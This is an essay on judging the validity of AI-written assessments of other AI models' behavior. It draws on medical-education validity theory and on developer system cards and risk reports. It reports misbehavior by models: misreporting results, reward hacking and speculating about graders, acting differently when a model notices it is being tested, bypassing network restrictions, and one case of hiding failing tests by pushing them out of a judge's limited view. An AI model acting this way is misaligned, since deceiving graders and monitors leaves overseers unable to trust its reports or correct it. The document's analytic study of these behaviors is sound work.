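# Validity standards for narrative, model-written assessments of AI system behavior

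## What model-written assessments are and what makes one valid

A narrative assessment is a written judgment of behavior that replaces or accompanies a score. A senior doctor writes one when she notes that a trainee explains diagnoses clearly but hurries frightened patients. Language models now write them too, often about other language models. An assessor model reads transcripts of several sessions with another model, the target, and describes what it found. A transcript is the record of one session and contains the messages, the target's calls to outside tools such as a code runner and, where available, the target's written reasoning.

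Readers of such an account usually care about those sessions only as evidence of the target's dispositions, that is, how it tends to behave under certain conditions, including conditions nobody has tried. Inferring dispositions from the sessions requires an argument, and specialists in educational testing, many of them in medical education, have worked out in some detail what that argument must contain.

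### Where models write about models

AI developers publish reports, known as system cards, on their models' capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 uses model-written prose in several ways. To learn how Opus 4.8 behaved during training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and had an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, summarize them in stages and rate every summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Researchers then read summaries and some of the transcripts behind them. They found that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes the model tried to guess what would satisfy a grader and drifted from what the task asked for. The card also reports an automated audit, in which one model questions the target in simulated scenarios and another judges the transcripts, and it includes a short review of its alignment chapter written by another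 model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models together, has a similar section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment.

Some of these texts are only one sentence long. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude to assess the conversation after each of its responses, so the assessor and the target are the same model. Claude names the kind of harm involved, if any, gives a priority for human review, notes whether it refused, and explains its assessment in one sentence.

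Incident investigations can be much larger. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated how a group of OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face. They had six days on OpenAI's premises. According to Semafor, the material came to about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people cannot read that much in six days, and the investigators relied on AI analysts.

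### What prose adds and what it can hide

Sherbino's *#KeyLIMEpodcast 122*, a review for medical educators, compares two comments on a trainee's communication. One is only a score, 3.4 out of 5. The other gives her something to change, because it points out that she used technical terms without explaining them. It also notes that her nonverbal manner put the patient at ease.

Narrative accounts of models are also useful because they can record exceptions and conditions. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 4.8, it found that the model got around restrictions less often than two earlier models did, except for restrictions on network requests, where it was about as bad as they were. An average over all restrictions would hide that exception, which anyone setting up the model's network access needs to know about. Anthropic also found that the model's answers to contested political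 questions could shift with the language of the request, a condition that a single score would omit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview likewise says the company added a section of staff impressions because formal evaluations often miss the subtler parts of a model's character.

Weaknesses in prose can be hard to notice, for example when it uses vague words for frequency. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 4.8 found "rare" attempts to get past a network filter, in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. It also found "rare" cases of the model handling errors against instructions and "very rare" attempts to get past an automated grader, with no figure for either. A reader will probably assume that these words mean about the same thing each time, and may be wrong.

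Cook, Kuper and colleagues (2016) explain in *When Assessment Data Are Words* that comments are harder to check than scores. An analyst can use scores to calculate how far raters agree, how much data is missing, and whether a good impression on one trait has inflated the scores for others, but has no such routine for comments. If an assessor leaves out a bad impression, nothing on the form shows that it is missing. Assessors also disguise criticism or withhold harsh judgments, and a long comment may contain very little information. This last warning applies even more to language models, which can write a fluent paragraph about anything.

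Scores have defects too. Cook and colleagues list several, including lenient and harsh raters, ratings bunched in a narrow range, and a false sense of objectivity. By their definition, qualitative assessment requires an analyst to go through the comments for themes, disagreements and counterexamples, and then write an interpretation. Turning comments into numbers may be useful, but it doesn't meet that definition. By that standard, the judge's ratings in an automated audit are scores, even though they come from reading transcripts, while the staged summaries of Opus 4.8's training come closer to narrative assessment.

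### Validity belongs to an interpretation and a use

Testing specialists generally define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test results for a proposed use. *Consequences Validity Evidence* (2016) traces this definition to Samuel Messick's 1989 work. On this view, validity is a hypothesis about what a result means and how it may be used, which evidence can strengthen or weaken but never prove.

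Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, extend the definition to written comments and explain it with a blood test. The prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because levels are often high in men without cancer, high levels lead to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not help the patient. The same test is still useful for monitoring the disease in men who have already been diagnosed and treated, so its value depends on the question the doctor wants it to answer.

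Evidence collected for one use of an assessment does not justify using it for another. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* gives the example of an exam that shows whether medical students may pass a pediatrics rotation. The evidence behind that exam would not justify using it to license pediatric residents. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* finds that the evidence for a checklist for preparing a surgical robot supports formative use (finding faults and improving) but not yet accreditation. Similarly, a summary of training transcripts could easily be good enough to show engineers where to look but far too weak to justify releasing a model.

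Scholars disagree about what "validity" should cover. Paul Newton describes the dispute in *An approach to understanding validation arguments* (2017), written for Ofqual, England's exams regulator. Some scholars confine validity to the quality of measurement, some extend it to the decisions people base on the result, and some to the effects of those decisions. Newton treats it as a matter of measurement, but agrees that people can make a bad decision based on a good measurement. For example, a top grade in computing may be accurate and still be a poor reason for a school to hire someone as a math teacher. He also explains that exam boards like the narrow definition because they do not control what employers do with a grade.

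That excuse is much weaker for an AI developer, which often commissions the assessment of its model and then makes the decision based on it. The broad reading therefore seems right for model-written assessments.

Reliability is a separate property, the degree to which repeated or independent assessments of the same target agree. It matters because an assessor that contradicts itself from one run to the next cannot be right both times. But assessments can also agree because they share the same mistake. If ten runs of one assessor model all conclude that the target reported its test results honestly, but none of them opened the test logs, their agreement is not evidence that the target was honest. Cook and Hatala argue more generally that even a large amount of evidence for reliability does not remove the need for the other kinds of evidence.

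### Kane's four inferences

Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, organized the argument for validity around the steps that lead from an observation to a decision. Each step relies on an assumption that may be false. Cook and Hatala describe the steps in a way that applies to comments as well as scores.

1. Scoring: the comment or score captures the important aspects of the performance that the assessor observed.
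2. Generalization: the comments or scores, put together, reflect performance across the whole range of test situations, including those the assessor happened not to see.
3. Extrapolation: performance in the test reflects performance in real life.
4. Implications: the performance is a sound basis for the decision, and acting on it does more good than harm.

Every step has to hold, so excellent work on scoring cannot make up for a failure of extrapolation. Kane also asks assessors to write out their intended use and their assumptions before they collect evidence, rank the assumptions by how doubtful they are, and test the most doubtful ones. He calls this plan the interpretation-use argument. The validity argument comes afterwards, when the assessors compare what they found with what they had planned to show. Cook and Hatala liken assessors at this stage to an attorney before a jury. The assessors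 present the best honest case, and the people who would use the assessment decide whether it is good enough for their own purpose, and should want more evidence when the stakes are higher.

### Messick's five sources of evidence

Messick's scheme is older and sorts the evidence by where it comes from.

- Content evidence concerns the match between the material in the assessment and the trait in question. For an assessor model this includes the choice of scenarios and the wording of its instructions.
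- Response process evidence concerns the path from the performance to the written record, for instance whether the assessor followed its instructions and read the transcript to the end.
- Internal structure is about how the parts of the assessment fit together. Agreement between assessors belongs here, which makes reliability one part of one source.
- Relations with other variables are the links between the result and measures from outside the assessment, including the absence of a link where none should exist.
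- Consequences are the good and bad effects of the assessment and of the decisions that follow from it.

Zhang and colleagues' figures for Claude's assessments of its own conversations are evidence based on relations with other variables. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. This evidence is useful, but it is only as good as the classifier, which is itself a prompted model, and the figures will not reveal kinds of misuse that both miss.

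Messick did not specify which source of evidence matters most in a given case, and Kane's sequence was partly a response to that. Neither scheme includes a rule for weighing all the evidence to reach one judgment. The Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* criticizes the official American testing standards for offering little help with this, and quotes the psychologist Lee Cronbach's 1971 remark that validation is never complete. Cook and colleagues have no strong preference between the schemes, and ask only that people look for evidence strategically and build a coherent argument from it.

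### Standards from qualitative research

Researchers who work with interviews and field notes have their own tests of rigor and tend to prefer the words credibility or trustworthiness to validity. Cook and colleagues argue that those tests fit into both schemes with little loss. Two of the four researchers work mainly in the qualitative tradition, and they accepted the vocabulary of testing for the pragmatic reason that it was already well developed and familiar to many educators. The table lists the seven standards and where each one mainly fits.

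| Standard | Meaning | Kane's inference | Messick's source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | The assessor adjusts what it collects as evidence comes in | Generalization | Content |
| Reflexivity | Assessors and analysts consider how their background and their ties to the subject color the account | Scoring, generalization | Response process, internal structure |
| Purposive sampling | Someone picks cases deliberately, to explore particular questions | Generalization | Content |
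| Thick description | The account has enough detail and quotation for a reader to picture the event | Scoring | Response process |
| Triangulation | The analyst compares different sources and follows up conflicts | Generalization, extrapolation | Internal structure, relations with other variables |
| Transparency | A reader can trace the route from raw material to conclusion | Generalization | Internal structure |
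| Transferability | A reader can judge whether the account would hold in another setting | Extrapolation | Relations with other variables |

Purposive sampling needs care when the assessor is a model. In this method, qualitative researchers choose informative cases and keep adding more until new ones stop producing new themes, a point they call saturation. This works well for discovering what a target does, but not for estimating how often it does it. An assessor that reads the 200 most suspicious transcripts out of 100,000 may describe a pattern very well, but it can't justify saying that the pattern occurs "usually" or "rarely".

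Cook and colleagues apply their approach to learning portfolios, in which medical residents choose samples of their own work and comment on them. They worry that residents will leave out whatever looks bad, and suggest that other people help choose the samples. Claude's assessment of its own conversations is similar, except that Claude doesn't choose which responses to assess, because it is asked for an assessment after every one. Its judgment can still be a problem, since a model that failed to notice the harm in a request while answering may also fail to notice it a moment later.

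The translated standards are a reasoned proposal about what to look for, but they come without evidence that assessments which meet them predict behavior better. Sherbino notes that the paper's examples of rigor are hypothetical, with no systematic search of the literature behind them, though he thinks the paper overemphasizes this limitation, since nobody had offered such a framework before.

### One claim, four ways to fail

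Suppose an assessor model reads 300 transcripts of a target model doing programming work and writes the kind of sentence these assessments contain: "This model rarely misreports its own work, and corrects itself when asked." Suppose also that the assessor found six misreports, the simulated user questioned four of them, and the target corrected all four.

The scoring inference holds only if six is the right count. A target that writes "all tests pass" has misreported only if the tests failed, and the proof is in the tool output, perhaps hundreds of pages earlier. An assessor that reads a summary, or only the closing message, will miss it. The count also depends on how the assessor defines misreporting. Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.8 has separate measures for deceiving the user on purpose, inventing the contents of files, leaving out important facts, and failing to disclose bad or lazy work.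 An assessor that counts only deliberate deception will more easily conclude that the target "rarely" misreports. The claim about correction is also hard to score, because some models back down whenever a user sounds doubtful, and in a transcript this looks just like honest correction. To tell the difference, the assessor would have to check what the target does when a user questions a true report.

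Suppose all the counts are right. Generalization is the step from these 300 sessions to all the sessions the test could have produced. If someone drew the 300 at random, six misreports give an estimate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Many readers would accept "rarely" for any rate in that range. The second half of the sentence is much less certain because it rests on only four events. Four corrections out of four are compatible, at the same confidence level, with a true correction rate as low as 40%. Both halves are worded with equal confidence, so the reader can't tell from the wording that the first rests on 300 observations and the second on four.

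The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. If most of the sessions were easy, the target model had little to cover up. In one evaluation in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, the model never misreported flawed results, and it was the first Claude model with such a record. Yet the same system card gives five examples of its shortcomings compared with human researchers, two of which Anthropic labels as fabrication and three as ignored correction. Anthropic chose these as examples of failure, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model fails in these ways, but they show that a model with an excellent record on one test of honesty can still ignore a correction during research work.

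Extrapolation applies the claim from the test to real use, and the target model itself may make this difficult. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and a target that suspects a grader may report its work with unusual care. Opus 4.8 readily told Anthropic's fully simulated audit sessions apart from real ones. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal states concluded that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 35% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect, and without those a reader cannot correct the 2% up or down. The test may also differ from real use because simulated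 users ask "did you really run the tests?" far more often than busy real users do.

Even if the claim holds in real use, it may not support the decision that someone wants to make. Suppose a company is considering dropping human review of the code that the target writes overnight. At 100,000 sessions a night, a 2% rate means 2,000 false reports. Nobody is there to question them, so the target's readiness to correct itself when asked doesn't help. The same claim could reasonably reassure a programmer who works alongside the target and questions it as she goes. The decision can also undermine the claim, because once people read that the target rarely misreports, they will probably question it less often.

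### What medical education can and cannot lend

Medicine has long based serious decisions on prose judgments by fallible observers, so it is a natural place to look for help. A supervisor sees part of a trainee's shift and writes a few sentences, which a committee that was not there later reads to decide whether the trainee may go on. *Shaping the right conditions in programmatic assessment* examined how examiners reach such high-stakes decisions from portfolios that were likely to be hard to judge. Good written feedback was important to the examiners' sense that they had enough information, and they looked for consistencies between sources. *Redeveloping a workplace-based assessment program for physicians using Kane’s validity framework* describes how Ontario's physician regulator rebuilt its peer assessment program on Kane's framework, partly because the framework accepts qualitative evidence.

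Validity theory is much stronger than the record of applying it. *A Scoping Review of Assessments in Undergraduate Medical Education* classed 88% of the studies it covered as quantitative and 1% as qualitative. It found evidence on internal structure in 47% of the studies and evidence on response process in only 11%, although much can go wrong in the response process for written comments. In a neighboring field, *Educational assessments in entry-level physical therapy education* found that only 5% of studies used Messick's framework, Kane's, or the two combined. AI developers can learn from medicine which validity questions to ask, but medicine has less evidence than its long experience would suggest about what happens when people ask those questions of prose.

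Developers have some advantages over medical schools. A trainee meets a particular patient once, but a developer can put a target into the same situation a hundred times, change one detail and run it again. The developer can therefore measure directly what a medical school has to infer from scattered observations. Assessors are also plentiful. Cook and colleagues warn that good comments take time and that analyzing them takes trained people, but Anthropic could have a model summarize several hundred thousand transcripts. The limit then becomes the human attention available to check the summaries. However, a hundred copies of one assessor amount to one opinion with some random variation, and nobody should count them as a hundred independent assessors. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a careful account of one version may describe a model that few people still use.

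The more serious difference is that assessor and target may share training. Anthropic used its own models to assess Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 summarized the training transcripts, Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 conducted the audit, and Mythos Preview also reviewed the chapter. The two auditors generally agreed, and switching between them never reversed a significant difference between models, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between models trained independently. Doctors who trained at the same hospital also share habits, but each has had other teachers and experiences outside it. If Anthropic's training gave its models a common idea of what an acceptable progress report looks like, the assessor will overlook the same omissions that the target makes. Triangulation then needs an assessor from another developer or, preferably, where it exists, evidence that does not depend on a model's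 reading, such as a log of whether the tests ran.

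## Deciding the use: feedback for developers or evidence for a release decision

An assessor that misses half of a model's faults may still be useful to an engineer looking for things to fix, because it finds faults she didn't know about. But if a company takes the same assessment as proof that the model is safe to release, it will release the model with the faults the assessor missed.

The people who commission an assessment should decide how it will be used before they choose scenarios or write instructions, because the use affects which mistakes matter and how much evidence is enough. Educators call a use formative when the aim is to find faults and improve whatever they are assessing, and summative when the aim is to make or justify a decision, such as promoting a trainee or releasing a model.

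### What each mistake costs

Suppose an assessor model reports that the target sometimes deletes files that nobody asked it to delete. An engineer needs an hour to check the report. If it is true and she ignores it, the damage will take up perhaps 100 hours later. Checking is worthwhile whenever p × L > C, where p is the probability that the report is true, L is the number of hours lost by ignoring a true report, and C is the number of hours needed to check. In this example p only has to exceed 1%, so an assessor that is wrong nine times out of ten is still useful to her. False reports cause large losses mainly when engineers skip the check and retrain the target to remove a fault it never had.

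A release decision depends on q, the probability that the model has a dangerous disposition that the assessment missed. If H is the resulting harm and B is the benefit of releasing the model, release makes sense only when q × H < B. If the harm is 10,000 times as large as the benefit, q must be below 1 in 10,000. Accurate reports about deleted files can't establish this, however many there are, because the company has to know how often the assessor misses a disposition that is present.

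When engineers use an assessor for feedback, they follow up the problems it reports, so they soon learn how many are false. They rarely go back to the transcripts it passed over. A team can therefore use an assessor for a year and come to trust it while learning little about the problems it misses, which are the errors that would matter most in a release decision.

### The case for replacing grades with prose

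Medical educators have also long debated which kind of judgment suits which purpose. Hanson, Rosenberg and Lane (2013), in *Narrative descriptions should replace grades and numerical ratings for clinical performance*, argue for prose. They describe how a supervisor fills in an ordinary rating form, a process in which something can go wrong at every step. She observes the trainee, recalls what she saw when the form arrives, matches it to the listed competencies, forms an overall picture, translates that picture into the form's wording and picks a number.

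They cite several kinds of evidence against the resulting numbers. Supervisors tend to agree on whether a trainee is above, at or below the expected level, but agree much less about particular skills, and adding descriptions to the points on the scale does not seem to make their ratings more accurate. During residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, ratings correlate more with the trainee's stage of training than with the skills the trainee shows. Grades from clinical rotations do not reliably predict later performance. Almost half of faculty believe that incompetent students go unidentified, and course directors believe that some students pass who should have failed.

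Hanson and colleagues accept that supervisors see different things in the same trainee, but they object that a number discards what each supervisor saw. One supervisor may give a trainee 3 out of 5 for being careful but slow, and another may give the same trainee a 3 for being quick but missing things. The scores match, although the supervisors saw opposite faults.

Their alternative starts by giving supervisors a shared framework for what to look for. Supervisors write down what they observe, and a core group of faculty sorts the descriptions and matches them to milestones, which are described stages of progress. This brings back a kind of scale, but the faculty who apply it have the descriptions in front of them, and anyone who doubts a placement can read them too.

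Much of this evidence also counts against written comments. Hanson and colleagues report that supervisors often leave the comment box empty or write "good job". They blame the form for inviting an overall impression, and expect a good framework to produce better prose. That is plausible, but they support it only with a proposal and some initial experience, which is much weaker evidence than a comparison with a well-run rating system. Their list of the steps in rating also comes from their own years of grading, and a supervisor who writes a description still has to observe, recall and form a picture, so she skips only the last step on that list.

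Another difficulty is that residency programs have to compare many applicants. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that this forces medical schools to rank their students. If schools sent only descriptions, selection committees would still have to rank the applicants, but they would do it in their heads, using a method nobody could check.

AI developers can avoid part of this dispute because they can store the transcript, the prose and the score together, whereas a supervisor's observation is lost once she has turned it into a rating of 3. The score is more convenient for comparing two versions over thousands of sessions, but the prose and the passage it refers to are more useful to an engineer who has to repair something.

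### When one comment has to coach and decide

Many medical programs use the same comment both as feedback and as evidence for decisions. In *Analysis of narrative assessments of internal medicine resident performance*, Klein, Snyder and colleagues (2024) studied 3,383 evaluations in which 597 faculty members commented on 698 residents at six American programs. The comments help programs decide whether a resident progresses, and their accrediting body requires programs to let residents review the assessments and learn from them. Programs also draw on the comments when writing letters of recommendation for jobs and fellowships.

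A supervisor who knows all this has reason to be careful, because an honest remark about slow notes could help the resident next week but hurt her job application two years later. One supervisor in the study advised a new resident to keep working on efficiency, presentations and notes, then added in brackets that "these are not problems, just areas they can get better". The advice was for the resident, but the supervisor seems to have added the bracket with a later reader in mind.

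Most comments in the study were positive and moderately specific. This alone doesn't prove leniency, since doctors who reach residency may well be good at their work. Hanson and colleagues have more direct evidence of leniency, reporting that supervisors sometimes tell a program director about a concern in conversation but refuse to write it down, for fear of damaging a career. The trainee then gets no warning, and the committee sees no reason in the written record to hold her back.

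Klein and colleagues had to separate these purposes to analyze the comments. They rated tone from very strong criticism to very strong praise, and counted a suggestion for improvement as criticism only if the supervisor had phrased it as a "red flag", a sign of serious concern. Assessor models could be instructed to make the same distinction by marking every observation as either something to improve or a reason to delay release, so that readers don't have to guess from the tone which is meant.

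Human assessors may be lenient because they don't want to disappoint a trainee, a motive that doesn't apply to an assessor model. But the people who write the model's instructions and publish its findings may still have reasons to favor leniency, such as a release date or the knowledge that customers and journalists will read the report. A developer who wants both a frank account for engineers and a public account should commission them as separate documents.

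### Many small observations and one decision

Cees van der Vleuten and colleagues, who study medical education, developed programmatic assessment to relieve this tension. They assume that no single assessment is strong enough to support an important decision. Each supervisor's note or test result is therefore a low-stakes data point, meant mainly to help the trainee learn. The trainee collects many of these from different people and by different methods. Much later, a committee reviews them all and makes the high-stakes decision. Regular interim reviews should keep the outcome from surprising anyone.

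No single comment can cause a trainee to fail, so the supervisor has less reason to soften it. Combining the notes also reduces the effect of a bad day or an unusually harsh observer. But the arrangement needs many notes, and supervisors are busy. In the study by Klein and colleagues, residents received an average of 4.8 evaluations with comments over a year of general medicine rotations. Trainees can also see that low-stakes notes add up to a high-stakes file, so some of the old caution will probably remain.

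Anthropic's process for assessing a new model is similar. Staff gather evidence from automated evaluations, from trials that measure how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, and from outside experts who attack it. Specialists write up the findings and colleagues comment on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic executive, then decides how the new model changes the company's assessment of risk. This leaves the decision to one person whose company sells the model, whereas a medical committee usually has several members, none of whom sells the trainee's services.

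In programmatic assessment, decision makers are also expected to find out why sources conflict. For example, some people who tried Opus 4.8 before release complained that it was overconfident about facts, but a dedicated evaluation found ten times less overconfidence than in Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledged that some of the feedback did not match its measurements, but judged that none of it importantly contradicted the overall picture. Both observations may be correct, since a model can become more careful about its own work and stay stubborn in an argument. A committee using van der Vleuten's method would want someone to test that explanation before relying on the evaluation to settle the question.

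### A review that looked for leads

Anthropic's review of Opus 4.8's training is a good example of formative use. Researchers went back to Opus 4.7's summaries at many points during training. Anthropic says the purpose was to learn what to look out for in the model's real-world behavior.

Opus 4.8 speculated about graders in several ways. It sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. In other cases, it worked out a scoring formula from a stated baseline score and optimized for it, presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong, or considered whether the task was a trap.

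This reasoning occurred in only about 0.1% of episodes, so a researcher who read 1,000 random transcripts would have a 37% chance of seeing no case at all. By screening several hundred thousand, Anthropic could collect enough cases to recognize the different forms. Staff then examined the model's internal activity and found signs of similar reasoning that Opus 4.8 had not written out. These signs appeared in a small fraction of episodes, which Anthropic judged not negligible.

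The review worked well as feedback for developers, and its gaps hardly matter for that use. If Opus 4.7 missed half of the cases, the true rate is 0.2%, and engineers should still investigate the same thing. Anthropic says the speculation had increased, but its comparison with earlier models was anecdotal. That is enough to give developers a lead, but too little to justify choosing between Opus 4.8 and its predecessor on this basis.

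Anthropic also reports that researchers saw no clear case of deceptive or very surprising action outside a rough attempt to solve the task, and no sign of unexpected coherent goals. Readers could easily take this as evidence for a release decision, but its strength depends on the share of cases the review would expose, which the system card does not give. If we round the sample to 300,000 transcripts and assume they were selected at random, finding no cases puts the true rate below about 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, provided the summaries and ratings would have exposed every case. If they would expose only one case in ten, the limit rises to about 1 in 10,000. The review sets no limit on the rate of any kind of deception that Opus 4.7 cannot recognize, however many transcripts it reads.

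Anthropic later put the finding about graders to a second use. In the system card, it concludes that the trend did not lead to more unwanted outward behavior and says it expects no significant new problems from it. This conclusion needs more support than the lead did, in particular a test of whether the model games its training by acting to earn reward instead of doing what the task requires. No evaluation tested specifically for that. Mythos Preview raised the point when it reviewed the chapter, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

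### A review that judged the risk

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is summative from the start. Its section on misalignment, which here means a model acting on aims its developers did not intend, makes its argument in numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. Another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. Later claims concern how well safeguards would limit the harm if something had been missed.

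Assessments of behavior are part of the evidence for the second of these claims. Anthropic supports it with experience of earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment. None of the four alone supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent, so that one would catch what another missed, and it is hard to be sure of that when the same company produced them all. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the overall rating for this kind of risk had risen from "very low" in the previous report to "low".

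METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

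Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that the assessment of the models' dispositions was valid. It would be justified even if that assessment were worthless, since a model that cannot do much harm is low-risk whatever its aims. It also may not hold for the next model, which may be capable enough for its dispositions to matter. Anyone who then cites the October review as proof that Anthropic's methods work will be attributing to Jurkovic and colleagues a claim they declined to make.

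The review describes itself as relatively lightweight, and it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, so these rights seem to have done little harm in this case. But three people who read a report can judge its reasoning much better than whether the underlying transcripts support it.

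METR had better access when it reviewed another part of the same report. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. The two judgments are compatible because they serve different decisions. An early warning should come too soon rather than too late, so plausibility may be reason enough to act on it, while concluding that catastrophe is likely would require far stronger evidence.

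### When the assessment becomes a training target

So far we have assumed that the target's behavior does not depend on the assessor. That changes when a developer rewards a model during training for the verdicts it receives. Suppose a judge model flags 90% of sessions in which the target misreports its work, and flags honest sessions so rarely that the error can be ignored. A clean verdict is then ten times as likely after an honest session as after a dishonest one. The developer then trains the target to get clean verdicts, and the share of flagged sessions falls from 9% to 0.5%.

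That result would come from a model that has nearly stopped misreporting, but also from one that still misreports in 8% of sessions in ways that the judge catches only one time in sixteen. If the developer has the second model, a clean verdict is now almost as likely after a dishonest session as after an honest one, so it is very weak evidence of honesty. No one can tell from the verdicts alone which model the developer has. Bad verdicts are still as strong as evidence as they were before, and may be stronger, because a target that still fails an assessment it has practiced for probably has a stubborn problem.

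Written assessments are as vulnerable to this as scores are, partly because the target writes much of what the assessor reads. In one session that Anthropic's monitoring picked up, a judge model kept sending Opus 4.8 back to work whenever it saw signs of failing tests. The judge received only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 opened the script behind the messages and decided that the judge was wrong. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced a large volume of clean output to push the earlier failures out of the judge's view. This was a single instance, but a narrative written from those last 400 kilobytes would have described a successful session.

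A developer can apply the same pressure without using any verdict as a reward. If a team assesses each snapshot of a model, adjusts the training and stops when the assessment is favorable, it has selected a model partly for its effect on the assessor. Ordinary formative use works this way, so an assessment that has guided development is weak evidence for a release decision. Examination boards deal with a similar problem by keeping some questions secret and retiring those that leak. Developers could likewise reserve an assessor and a set of scenarios for the release decision, and replace them once anyone has used their findings to fix something.

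Anthropic takes a step in this direction by sharing no tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs between training and the evaluations in its alignment assessment of Opus 4.8, apart from the review of training itself. This protects against a model that has learned particular scenarios, but less well against a general habit of satisfying model judges, which would carry over to new scenarios if the judges in training and testing reward the same behavior. Outsiders have trouble telling how strong this habit is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks while it remains hard to know whether training taught the models to game them. A developer who wants credit for a favorable account should at least publish which assessors and scenarios influenced training, and how often the team consulted them during that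 process.

### What each use requires

The table applies Kane's four inferences to four common uses. The requirements get stricter from top to bottom, and evidence that meets them for one use may be useless for the next.

| Use | Scoring | Generalization | Extrapolation | Implications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding leads | Each lead points to a passage that someone can check; many may be false | Hardly needed, though a varied sample turns up more | Needed only once a lead looks real | The faults found are worth the hours of checking |
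| Comparing versions | The assessor makes the same errors, at the same rate, on both versions, and neither has trained against it | Both versions face the same scenarios, often enough to separate a difference from chance | The difference persists in real use, and one version is no better than the other at noticing tests | The difference is large enough to affect the choice |
| Supporting a release | The developer knows how often the assessor misses the behaviors that matter | The sessions cover the expected uses, including uncommon ones | The target behaves in real use much as it did in tests | With safeguards in place, the expected harm is acceptable given the benefit |
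| Ruling out a danger | The assessor catches nearly every case, including disguised ones | The search is large and hard enough for a finding of "none" to set a low limit on the rate | The target could not have recognized the tests and held back | Even a rate just under that limit would be tolerable |

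## Choosing the behavior the assessor reads

Once a developer knows which decision an assessment has to support, it still needs to choose which sessions the assessor will read. Careful reading cannot make up for a poor choice. If the target had no access to files in any of the sessions, the assessor can't find out whether it deletes them carelessly, and will either leave the subject out of the profile or guess. People who read the profile may not notice the gap in evidence, because "the model is careful with files" could be based on a month of ordinary work or on five made-up emergency scenarios.

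### An automated audit, step by step

Much of the behavior described in recent system cards comes from automated audits, in which one model invents situations for another. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, in October 2025. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains it and documents the current version in *Inspect Petri*. One of Petri's built-in scenarios, which tests for sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) toward a user in a manic episode, shows how an audit runs.

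1. A researcher writes a scenario description, or seed, in ordinary language. The one in this example is a single paragraph.
2. An investigator model, which Petri's documentation calls the auditor, fills in the rest. It invents the user, writes the user's messages and drafts the system prompt, the standing instructions that the target receives before the conversation. If the scenario needs an email account or a code runner, the investigator makes up the tool and whatever the tool returns.
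3. The target replies and the investigator adapts. When the target pushes back, the investigator can rewind the conversation and try another approach. By default the audit stops after 30 turns.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions. It justifies each score in writing and cites the messages it relied on.

An investigator model writes nearly everything the target model replies to. An assessor reading the transcript therefore sees the target's dispositions mixed with the investigator's storytelling.

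In Anthropic's first trial of Petri, on 14 models with 111 seeds, some models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing, but did so much less when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act. GPT-5's average score for this behavior fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Some models even reported employers for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that familiar story patterns influenced the models more than any coherent drive to prevent harm. Two honest assessors could write opposite profiles of the same model if one read the sessions with the permissive system prompt and the other read the rest.

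For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran its own larger audit. Researchers supplied about 1,300 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, and two investigator models pursued each one, for a total of about 2,600 sessions. The investigators were Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards, which Anthropic expected to be especially good at drawing out misuse. A session can contain dozens of separate conversations because the investigator may rewind or restart. The investigator can also insert messages that the target appears to have written, or give the target real tools in a sandbox (an isolated computer). Some sandbox sessions use copies of Anthropic's real code and begin with a real work session from its staff.

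### Where the behavior comes from

| Source | Coverage | Realism |
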